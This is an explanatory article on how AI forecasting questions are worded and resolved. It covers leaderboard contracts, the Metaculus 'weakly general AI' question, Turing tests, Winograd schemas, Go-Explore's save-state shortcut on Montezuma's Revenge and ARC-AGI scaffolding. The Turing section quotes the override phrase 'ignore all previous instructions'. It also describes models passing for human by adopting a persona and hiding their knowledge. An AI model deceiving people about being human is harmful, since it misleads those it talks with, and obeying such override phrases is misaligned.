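# When AI milestones arrive in forms their forecasting questions did not anticipate

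## What an AI forecasting question consists of

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, with rules for settling the answer. Forecasters assign a probability to each possible answer and can check their accuracy once the answer is known. Many of these questions now concern artificial intelligence, such as when a program will win a medal in mathematics, which company will have the best model at the end of the year, or whether a machine will solve a famous open problem. The probabilities feed into wider estimates of where the field is going. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists prediction markets alongside expert surveys and projections from computing power as ways of estimating when artificial general intelligence might arrive. The review defines the term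 as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

Some forecasting sites collect probabilities directly. Metaculus, for example, combines its users' forecasts into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Other sites are prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on an outcome. A contract typically pays one dollar if the outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, so a trader who will pay 60 cents for it is acting roughly as if the outcome had a 60% probability. The answer to a question may be a yes or no, a number, or a date. Every question ends with a resolution, the official ruling on the answer used for scoring or payment.

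### One question taken apart

Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on events, uses a one-page set of terms called *TOPMODEL* as a template for a simple AI question. It fills in the name of an AI model and a date whenever it lists a new contract. Kalshi's example of a model is Gemini-Exp-1206, an experimental release from Google.

The headline is the short version that people see first. For this contract, it might be "Will Gemini-Exp-1206 be the top AI model on January 31?" The fine print underneath contains the detailed rules that make the headline answerable and govern the resolution. "Top" means first on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type in a request, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model. The contract first uses a column called Rank (UB), which allows for statistical uncertainty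 by making a model's rank one plus the number of models that beat it by a clear statistical margin. Several models can therefore share first place, so Kalshi breaks ties by highest score, then most votes, then earliest release. If a developer renames a model, the contract follows the new name.

A resolution source is the publication, body or website that the rules name in advance as deciding the outcome. For this contract it is LMSYS, the group that started the leaderboard. The deadline is 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time on the chosen date, and the outcome depends on what the leaderboard shows at that moment, regardless of later revisions. The resolver is the person, panel or voting system that applies the rules to what happened. Here it is Kalshi, which may open a review before it pays out and may determine the payouts itself if nobody can establish the ranking on the day.

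Small changes to these parts make a different question, even when the headline stays almost the same. The only rule on the page for Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, a set of contracts on the same leaderboard, is that the contract on OpenAI resolves YES if OpenAI has a number-one model before January 1, 2027. Read literally, this requires only a single day in first place. Under the rules of Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, only the company in first place at the end of the year wins. A company that led in March but trailed at the end of December would therefore win on Solflare and lose on Polymarket. The treatment of ties also differs. If two companies are still level after the earlier tie-breaks, Polymarket ranks them alphabetically so that the contract has a winner, which would put Google ahead of xAI.

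Polymarket tells traders in its documentation that a question's title describes it, while the rules define how it resolves. Metaculus likens its resolution criteria to a legal contract, and they override a question's background text where the two conflict. The resolution date listed on Metaculus is often approximate, so an author who wants a firm deadline has to write it into the question's text.

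A forecasting question can be about what its resolution source does or about a fact the source is used to establish, and a reader can easily miss which one applies. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* gives an example of each. A question on when the World Health Organization will announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic concerns the announcement itself, while one on whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA concerns the temperature. Metaculus assumes that a question's author wants the true answer unless the wording stresses otherwise, and its staff will try to replace a source that has closed or become inadequate. Kalshi's contract on the top model, by contrast, depends only on the leaderboard at ten o'clock.

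### Who resolves

Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve questions on the site. They can resolve a yes-or-no question as YES or NO, call it ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Ambiguous resolution and annulment both cancel the question, so no forecast on it earns or loses points. For a few unusually important questions, the site appoints a resolution council, an individual or group that decides on its own authority.

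Manifold, a market where users stake play money, lets whoever wrote a question decide how it resolves. Its founders listed this, along with letting anyone open a market, among the main differences from older platforms. Under Manifold's guidance, moderators may resolve a question if its creator has gone quiet, or correct a blatant mistake. If the creator's reading is defensible, "even if poorly", they may comment but must not change the resolution.

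Each Polymarket market has rules that name a source, an end date and a treatment of edge cases. Anyone may then propose the outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands if nobody objects within two hours. An objector must post a bond of the same size, which leads to a new proposal. If someone objects again, the outcome is decided by a vote among holders of a digital token issued by UMA, the outside system that Polymarket uses for settlement. A disputed market takes four to six days to settle. Kalshi uses a simpler process, described in its *Market Outcomes*, in which the exchange applies the contract's rules to information from the named source, usually when the source's data come in.

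In a private bet, the parties decide who won or choose a judge to do so. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, by Juan Gil of the research group Rethink Priorities, describes one such bet. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for under $100. As the date approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to define them.

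A question's answer can depend on who resolves it. When Cardi B danced in a Super Bowl halftime show without audibly singing, Polymarket counted it as a performance, but Kalshi read its own terms more conservatively, according to the law firm Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*.

### Target and criterion

A forecasting question has a target, which is the ability or event its author wants to learn about, and a criterion, which is the checkable condition the author writes into the question to stand for the target. When the criterion is based on Rank (UB), people usually want to know which company is ahead or how capable the best systems have become.

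Question authors accept this substitution because most interesting targets cannot be resolved as stated. Two mathematicians could watch the same system for a year and disagree on whether "AI can do research mathematics" had come true. Forecasts of broad targets also change a great deal with the wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are 69 years apart even though the descriptions sound similar. The second description does, however, also require employers to put the machines to work.

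A more definite question is *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*, which a user posted on Manifold. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each. The target is presumably an AI that can do mathematics of the highest order largely on its own. The question resolves YES only if, by December 31, 2031, the AI has received credit as the principal solver, a reputable peer-reviewed journal has published the solution, and mathematicians generally accept it. Recognition by the Clay Institute is not required. If an AI found a correct proof in the autumn of 2031 but referees were still reading it at the end of the year, the question would resolve NO.

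Gil calls a question misaligned when its letter diverges from its spirit, and he treats this as a matter of degree. A stand-in for the thing that matters is harmless as long as it gives substantial information about it. Press reports, for example, are a fine way to settle a bet on an election. His example of a failure is an old contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give any, so the contract resolved as though there had been no launch. Gil does not think the drafting was obviously careless, since confirmations and launches usually go together.

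A question's target and its criterion can each be met or not, which gives four combinations. When both are met or neither is, the resolution matches what the headline led readers to expect. The missile contract resolved NO even though its target was met. The same could happen with an AI milestone under Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, where the listed rules count only a positive proof unless a market specifically includes counterexamples. If a machine refuted one of the conjectures, it would have done mathematics of the same order, but the market would still resolve NO. A question can also resolve YES without its target being met. For example, a company could tune a model to the tastes of the people who vote on Chatbot Arena and take first place with a system that is worse at difficult work than its rivals.

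### The arithmetic of a resolution

How far a forecast on the criterion departs from the probability of the target depends on how often the two mixed cases occur. The probability of a YES is the sum of the two ways of getting one:

P(YES) = P(target) × P(YES | target) + P(no target) × P(YES | no target)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(YES | no target) is the probability that the question resolves YES given that the target has not arrived.

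Suppose the target is an AI that can do research mathematics by some date, and the criterion is a high score on a difficult mathematics test. The target has a 0.30 chance of arriving. If it arrives, the chance that some system also gets the score in time, under the stated conditions, is 0.80. If it doesn't, the chance that a system gets the score some other way is still 0.20. These numbers are invented but not extreme, and they divide the possibilities as follows.

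| | Question resolves YES | Question resolves NO |
|---|---|---|
| Target arrives | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 |
| Target does not arrive | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 |

Adding up the YES column gives P(YES) = 0.38. The table also shows how likely the target is to have arrived once the question has resolved. That probability is 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, after a YES, and 0.06/0.62, or about 10%, after a NO. A YES therefore raises the probability of the target from 30% to about 63%, which is still far from the certainty a reader might infer from a headline announcing the result.

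A forecaster who has read the fine print will answer 0.38, because the platform rewards forecasts of the resolution. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a scoring rule as a function that turns a prediction and an outcome into a number, and the outcome used is the official one. The Brier score, a common rule, penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting YES as 1 and NO as 0. Someone who forecasts 0.38 on this question expects a penalty of 0.38 × 0.62² + 0.62 × 0.38², which is about 0.236. Someone who instead forecasts 0.30, their probability for the target, expects 0.242. The difference is small on one question, but forecasting the resolution always gives the lower expected penalty. The incentive is plainer in a market, where a trader who buys a contract worth 38 cents for 30 expects to gain 8 cents.

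Readers who see only the headline will take 0.38 as the probability that AI will be able to do research mathematics, but in this example that probability is 0.30. The gap of eight percentage points is the difference between the table's two mixed cells (0.14 − 0.06), not the result of a forecasting error.

The gap between P(YES) and the probability of the target can close without the question getting much better. If the chance of a YES when the target has not arrived fell from 0.20 to about 0.086, the mixed cells would both hold 0.06. P(YES) would then equal the target's probability of 0.30, but one YES in five would still come without the target. The problem is worse when the target is far off. With a target probability of 0.05 and the original 0.80 and 0.20, P(YES) is 0.23, and the target has arrived in only about 17% of YES cases, because it fails to arrive 95% of the time and a fifth of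 those cases still resolve YES.

Of the three inputs, P(YES | no target) is probably the hardest to estimate, because the forecaster has to imagine routes to meeting the criterion that the question's author did not have in mind. Developers can build a specialised system for a single test, using methods that carry over to little else. They can also surround a general model with scaffolding, software that gives it tools, repeated attempts, memory or a way to check its answers, and pay for enough computing power to reach a score the model could not reach alone. Contamination, where test questions or answers appear in a model's training data or can be looked up during the test, can produce a high score with little of the ability behind it.

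AI systems can also reach the target, or come close to it, in a form that the criterion may not cover. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language. Some people had planned for formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Official certification can also lag behind a machine-found proof. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026, and three days later the Clay Institute described the problem as "apparently" settled, according to MathWorld, but did not award the prize.

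## Tests passed by specialised methods

To make a question less likely to resolve YES when its target hasn't been reached, an author can require several unrelated feats at once, hoping that a trick that works for one will fail on the rest. Metaculus has had such a question open since early 2020, on the date of the first "weakly general" AI system. The target is a machine with roughly the breadth of ability of an ordinary person, and the criterion is a set of four tests, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated human.

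### Four tests and one system

To count, an AI system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test as demanding as the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, in which judges converse by text and try to tell the program from a person;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to (the fine print suggests a set called WinoGrande);
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
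- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system has to do all four tasks, and it should be able, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This clause is meant to exclude a program cobbled together from separate sub-systems, such as an SAT solver combined with a game player. A developer could still satisfy it by training one neural network on all four tasks, though nobody seems to have done so. That network could do the tasks and talk about them, yet might be hopeless at a fifth.

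The question's wording has changed over the years, judging by the copies that people have pasted into forum discussions. An early copy defines "an artificial general intelligence", while a later one defines an "AI system". More importantly, most copies, including the text that commenters were arguing over in 2024, require the system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though it can include other mathematics problems. At least one copy has no such limit. Under that version, GPT-4 probably met the SAT requirement in 2023, when its developer OpenAI reported a score of 700 out of 800. If the limit applies, a resolver may never be able to tell, because the companies that build large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of it, seldom disclose what those collections contain.

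According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the predicted date for the question came forward by about 25 years after early 2020, to January 2026. The question was still open around the middle of 2026, when a Metaculus listing showed a median of September 3, 2027, with the middle half of the probability running from September 2026 to November 2029. A listing from earlier that year showed a median of June 23, 2028.

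Some observers think only one condition is left. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left the Atari game. The question requires one model to meet every condition, but newer models generally keep the abilities of older ones, so the split across three models matters less than how they passed and whether they passed the tests specified in the question's detailed criteria or easier, related ones.

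### The Turing test and the uses of a persona

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing also predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the 70% figure is part of this prediction, not part of the test.

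In June 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges (33%) that it was human in a contest at the Royal Society in London. The organisers treated Turing's 30% prediction as a pass mark, although he had not proposed it as one, and the University of Reading announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

Goostman's programmers had presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, in Ukraine, who spoke English as a second language. When the program had no suitable reply to a judge's question, it would dodge, make a joke or ask a question back, often in clumsy English. These replies look fairly normal from a 13-year-old writing in a foreign language, whereas from an adult native speaker they would look like a machine losing track of the conversation. The persona lowered the standard of conversation that the program had to imitate, without adding to the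 program's abilities.

Jones and Bergen (2025) provide much better evidence in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each round, a judge held two text conversations side by side, one with a person and one with an AI system, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The win rate is the share of rounds in which the judge took the AI system for the person, so a rate of 50% means the judges did no better than chance.

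OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 each played in two versions. One version had a brief instruction to convince the judge that it was human, and some facts about the study and recent news. The other also had the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a check on the judges, Jones and Bergen included an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They analysed 1,023 games.

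| System | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human far more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, its win rate halved. The model had the same knowledge in both conditions, so the difference must come from its manner. How the judges questioned witnesses helps explain why manner mattered so much. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and the reason they gave most often for a verdict was linguistic style, such as a typo. The most accurate judges either wrote something strange to see how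 the witness would react or tried a jailbreak, a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions" that can make a language model drop its role.

It would be unfair to class this result with Goostman's. ELIZA did poorly, which shows that the judges could spot a weak program, and a model that keeps up an open-ended conversation in slang still has to follow what the other person is saying. Actors also need to be given a part, so the model's need for one does not discredit the result. But the outcome of a test of general intelligence should not depend on whether the candidate uses slang, and Jones and Bergen do not base their case on general intelligence. They describe the test as at its core a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing.

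Results in other studies vary with the set-up. *Who are you?* cites a game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but 60% when the partner was a bot. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in a three-party test held in Finnish in May 2026, for which 66 people registered.

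None of these was the test the Metaculus question calls for. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest that began in 1991 and gave a bronze medal to the most humanlike program. The silver medal was for a program that could fool the judges, and nobody ever won it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a forum post, reconstructs the format of the finals from archived pages. Four judges took turns questioning four programs and four people for 25 minutes per round, and a program needed to fool half of the judges. The 2018 contest was the last of this kind. The organisers held a very different one without judges in 2019, then discontinued the prize.

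A result from only four judges is noisy. If the judges decide independently, a perfect imitation, which each judge takes for the human half the time, has an 11/16 chance (about 69%) of fooling at least two of them and winning the medal. By the same arithmetic, a program with ELIZA's win rate of 23% would get the medal about 23% of the time. This second figure is not a forecast, because expert judges with 25 minutes would push ELIZA's win rate well below 23%. The Metaculus condition requires a system to pass "reliably", presumably to guard against a lucky medal, but it doesn't specify a number of repetitions.

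Metaculus administrators have said they interpret the condition as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Five minutes of small talk with undergraduates does not obviously qualify, so Mollick's tally is generous to GPT-4.5. Forecasters have had trouble with related questions too. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened two years after the final contest and resolved as "Ambiguous". On Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters collectively put the chance at 60%.

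The Turing condition could also keep the main question open long after AI had reached the target. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* quotes Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the 2018 bronze, as saying that an exact figure for the population of Norway would not seem very humanlike, whereas "no idea" would. To pass, a strong model therefore has to appear much less knowledgeable than it is. It also has to drop the refusals that companies train into their products, because a judge who asks for a weapons recipe and receives a polite lecture can tell that it came from a machine. Few companies have much reason to build such a system and put it before expert judges, and the question cannot resolve until somebody does.

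### Winograd schemas and an attempted repair

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed an alternative to the Turing test in 2011, partly because he thought free conversation rewarded evasion. His test consists of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." A reader takes "it" to mean the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase, although the grammar is unchanged. People get this right because they know that an object has to be smaller than whatever it goes into. A program that relies only on which words tend to appear together should score near 50%, since neither "big" nor "small" is particularly associated with trophies or suitcases.

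Some Winograd schemas are less well made, because a program can solve them by word association alone. *WinoGrande* (2019), by Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, gives the example "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators". A person can work out who "they" are by thinking about who ate whom, and why. A program can instead count how often "predators" appears near "lions" and near "zebras" in a large body of text, and pick the animal with the higher count. Replacing "predators" with "meaty" changes the right answer to the zebras and is meant to defeat this method. But "meaty" is associated with prey, so the program can still answer correctly.

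In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018), Trinh and Le used language models to extend the trick to sentences like the one about the trophy. They put each candidate in the pronoun's place and had a model estimate which version was more probable, "because the trophy is too big" or "because the suitcase is too big". This got about 64% of the original schemas right. By 2019, language models with extra training on pronoun puzzles were scoring above 90%, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023). Two of that paper's contributors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the challenge. In retrospect, they treat it as a surrogate task, a stand-in for common sense that machines could master without showing whether they had any.

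WinoGrande was an attempt to repair the test. Sakaguchi and colleagues paid people online to write roughly 44,000 new problems, then used software to remove the easy ones. A language model called RoBERTa converted each sentence into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a random portion of the problems, predicted the answers to the rest from those numbers alone. If the classifiers kept getting a problem right, it probably contained a giveaway association, so the researchers removed it. They repeated this until few such problems remained. People scored 94% on the remaining problems, while the best models of the time scored between 59% and 79%, depending on how much training data they had.

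The Metaculus question recommends the WinoGrande version of the test, and this choice affects the tally. GPT-3, which had no special training on pronoun puzzles, scored between 88% and 90% on the original schemas but at best 78% on WinoGrande, according to OpenAI's paper. Mollick credited GPT-3 with meeting the condition, but it fell about 12 points short on the recommended version. The first systems to pass were specialised. ST-MoE, a Google model tuned on WinoGrande's practice problems, reached about 96% in 2022.

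It is hard to say how much the repair achieved. The filter could remove only the clues a 2019 model detected, and a larger model may well detect subtler ones. The larger model may also have learned, from a lot of text about packing, that big things do not fit into small ones. The score alone does not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the saved game

In the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb down a ladder, cross a rope, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. Most game-playing programs learn by reinforcement, trying actions more or less at random and repeating whatever raised the score, and random button-pressing almost never gets as far as the key. In 2015 a well-known DeepMind program matched a professional tester on many Atari games but scored zero on this one. The question's author could reasonably suppose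 that a machine able to explore the whole game would need some sort of curiosity and planning.

Researchers at Uber then found another way. They announced Go-Explore in November 2018 and described it in *Go-Explore* (2019), by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues. Its first phase works like this:

1. The program shrinks each screen to a tiny, coarse greyscale picture, so that nearly identical situations count as the same place, or "cell".
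2. For every cell it has reached, it stores the moves that led there and a saved copy of the whole game at that moment.
3. It chooses a cell from this archive, with a preference for those it has seldom visited.
4. It loads the saved copy, which puts it back in that cell at once, with no need to play its way there.
5. It makes random moves from that point, and stores any new cells that it finds. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter path, it replaces the old record.

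It repeats the last three steps a vast number of times. This stage uses no neural network and produces a long list of button presses, which works only if the game responds identically every time. A second phase turns the list into a player that can cope with small random disturbances. A neural network starts near the end of the recorded run and trains until it can finish, then starts a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning.

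The finished networks averaged more than 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous best. When the researchers defined cells using some knowledge of the game, such as the explorer's position and the keys held, the average rose above 650,000. The best runs approached 18 million, while the human record was about 1.2 million.

Other researchers objected to the saved copies because human players cannot jump back to an arbitrary earlier moment, the competing programs had not done so, and a robot in a real building never could. Much of the game's difficulty lies in getting back to a promising spot without dying, and Go-Explore had removed that difficulty by exploiting a feature of the software that runs the game. The developers replied that a simulator's ability to save is a fair resource because engineers often train a system in simulation before using it elsewhere. They added that the network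 from the second phase plays without loading saved copies.

*First return, then explore* (2021), by the same researchers, describes a version without the resets. They trained a network to return to a chosen cell by playing the game, and it averaged nearly 98,000 points. This addresses the main objection, although the cells were defined using knowledge of the game.

Neither version would satisfy the Metaculus condition, because it limits playing time to 100 hours. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. Go-Explore used billions, and one billion frames is more than 4,600 hours of play. The limit on the system's experience therefore excluded a specialised method without the question's author needing to foresee it.

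A question's restrictions on methods can greatly change its answer. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) concerned the highest score that a model without "domain knowledge" would achieve on the game by February 2023. The median forecast was 1.08 million, but the answer was 43,791, about what Go-Explore had scored years earlier without such knowledge. Forecasters may have expected rapid progress or had in mind the far higher scores achieved with domain knowledge. Only 35 people took part, so this is limited evidence.

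A more loosely worded milestone was probably reached earlier. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when a program could beat professional game testers at all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge. In April 2020, AI Impacts' *Atari early* concluded that DeepMind's Agent57 had probably met this milestone by beating a human baseline on the 57 games that researchers usually use. Agent57 trained a new network for each game and used an immense amount of play, so it would have failed the Metaculus question's requirements for a single unified system and limited playing time.

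Others would resolve the question by its intention. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an early OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, argues that the weakly general question had been met "in spirit" since 2020, and that the Montezuma condition had been met "per its original intention". Its evidence for the Montezuma claim is that the agent finished a homemade platform game of what the post calls similar abstract complexity. The agent did so only after the tester told it that it had fallen off a ladder and should keep pressing up. The post also misstates the question's terms, giving the length of the required Turing test as two hours, which is a requirement of a different Metaculus question.

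### Moved goalposts or a poor test

When a machine passes a test that people once thought demanding, critics tend to reply that the test showed less than people had assumed, and the machine's supporters accuse them of moving the goalposts. The argument resumed in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the Winograd paper with Kocijan, answered that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post from the consulting firm Forrester, finds Huang's claim closer to marketing than measurement, but its main complaint is about the critics. It argues that Marcus had helped to write one definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several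 of them closer to superintelligence.

Some people think that results should settle the matter. They argue that anyone can reinterpret a test once the result is known, and that the only protection against this is a criterion written down beforehand. In their view, how a machine gets a result makes no difference, just as aeroplanes count as flying even though they do not flap their wings. They also argue that if failing the test would have counted against the machines, passing it should count in their favour.

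Their opponents point out that few people care much about Montezuma's Revenge itself. A pass is interesting as evidence of wider ability, and it is evidence only if a system without that ability would normally fail. This works fairly well for people because human abilities tend to occur together. A student who does well on the SAT can nearly always hold a conversation and learn a video game. Machine abilities need not be grouped in the same way. It is easy to make the mistake of inferring wider ability from a machine's pass, and experts in other fields have made similar inferences, as the mathematician Daniel Litt did about what a machine-written paper worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics* would imply.

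Suppose, using invented figures, that a system has a 10% chance of having the wider ability before it is tested, and that systems with the ability pass 90% of the time. If systems without it pass only 2% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system has the ability from 10% to 83%. If someone then discovers a shortcut that lets systems without the ability pass 40% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 20%. A critic who becomes less impressed on learning how Go-Explore worked may therefore not have changed standards. The critic's standard applied to the wider ability, and the test turned out to be weaker evidence of that ability than people had thought.

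Critics can use this defence after any pass, because every winning system is specialised in some respect, and a critic who identifies that respect only after the result can never be shown wrong. The critic should therefore have to say what else the system will fail at. For Goostman, that was longer questioning by someone who knew about chatbots. For Go-Explore, it was an unfamiliar game without a new training run. If the system then manages those things too, the charge of specialisation has failed and the critic should concede. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) makes a rather loose prediction of this sort. He calls the model's results on the ARC-AGI puzzles impressive but no proof of AGI, and expects "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world.

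The claim that methods make no difference holds when the tested result is itself what people care about. If a fraudster needs a chatbot to pass for a person over five minutes of messages, it doesn't matter to the fraudster or the victims whether the chatbot has general intelligence. Jones and Bergen's experiment is a fairly direct measure of deception, with the persona as part of the technique, but its 73% result is much weaker evidence of general intelligence.

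Psychologists say that a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language model benchmarks. With a team of 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found frequent weaknesses in how researchers had defined the ability being tested, chosen tasks to represent it and scored the answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Their recommendations include defining the ability before building the test, keeping other skills from affecting the score, and arguing explicitly that the test represents the ability.

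This supports the critics' premise, but it also limits what they can conclude from low scores. If nobody has shown that a benchmark measures reasoning, a low score is poor evidence that a model cannot reason, and sceptics have cited low scores as readily as anyone. Arguments for or against a test's validity are best made before the results come in.

Some evidence also suggests that a test can be a fair guide to wider ability even when its content seems irrelevant. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, a 2026 paper, language models tried to pass for one another, with 50 to 80 trials for each pairing. The test used no benchmark questions, yet it ranked the models in broadly the same order as established leaderboards. Skill at imitation seems to go with general ability, at least among these models. But they were general-purpose models that nobody had built to win an imitation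 game, and the correlation could easily break down once developers started to build for that goal, as Goostman's developers had for the version that competed in 2014.

On balance, the critics have the better account of what a pass shows, and readers who see the answer later are entitled to ask how the winning system worked before concluding anything about general intelligence. But their opponents have the better account of how to resolve a question, because people who forecast on the weakly general question are equally entitled to a resolution under its fine print, however the system worked.

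According to figures that Marcus reproduces from ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, and beat human performance on 96% of its levels. That is much closer to what the remaining Atari condition, Montezuma's Revenge, was meant to detect than anything Go-Explore did, but it does not count towards resolution. Someone still has to test a single system on the 1984 game and measure its hours of play. The median of September 2027 is therefore partly a forecast of whether anyone will run that test.

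## Scaffolding, tools and computing power

The two figures for GPT-6 Astra come from the same model in different set-ups. Astra scored 63% when the only information it could carry between moves was the notes it had chosen to keep. It beat human performance on 96% of levels when OpenAI's own software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the history of long games. With that software its overall score was 98.6%, and a run at a lower reasoning setting reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% figure in its announcement (EconoTimes, 2026).

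Anyone who asks whether "an AI" will score 80% on such a test therefore has to decide what the AI includes. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out what goes into a score. In simplified form:

score = h(ability; protocol, budget, judge) + noise

Here h is one version of one benchmark. The protocol covers the instructions and scaffolding, the budget is the computing power spent on answering, and the judge is the scoring procedure. Nobody can solve this equation for ability, and Costa offers it only to keep track of assumptions. But it shows how a score can rise while ability stays fixed.

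### One puzzle and eight thousand programs

The ARC-AGI tests provide the longest record of this problem. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher, published a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, "before" and "after", and a "before" grid on its own. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing grid. In one puzzle, the "before" grids contain wandering green lines on a black background. In the "after" grids, every black area completely enclosed by green lines has turned yellow, and everything else is unchanged. Most people see this within seconds. Chollet wanted to test the ability to learn something new from very little evidence, and every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help much.

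The puzzles were hard for computers. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them by trying out combinations of hand-written grid operations. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, solved about 5% when simply given the puzzles.

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, describes how he got ten times that score from the same model, though on a different set of puzzles. His script told GPT-4o to write a Python program that would turn each puzzle's "before" grids into its "after" grids, rather than asking it for the missing grid directly. The script showed it the puzzle as a picture and in several text versions, along with worked examples of careful reasoning. It collected about 5,000 programs per puzzle, ran them all on the puzzle's examples and kept the 12 most promising. It then showed GPT-4o what each of the 12 had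 produced and collected about 3,000 attempted corrections. Finally, it took the programs that got every example right, ran them on the remaining grid and submitted the three most common results.

The method works because a rare success is enough, provided something can recognise it. If each program has a probability p of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k programs is right is

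1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of being right, 5,000 attempts will include a right one 99.3% of the time. Picking out the right program is normally hard, but here it takes almost no effort, because a wrong program seldom reproduces all the examples exactly. If the chance is one in 100,000, though, 5,000 attempts succeed only about 5% of the time. The chance probably varies by several orders of magnitude between puzzles, which would explain why Greenblatt's score rose by a fairly steady three percentage points each time he doubled the number of programs.

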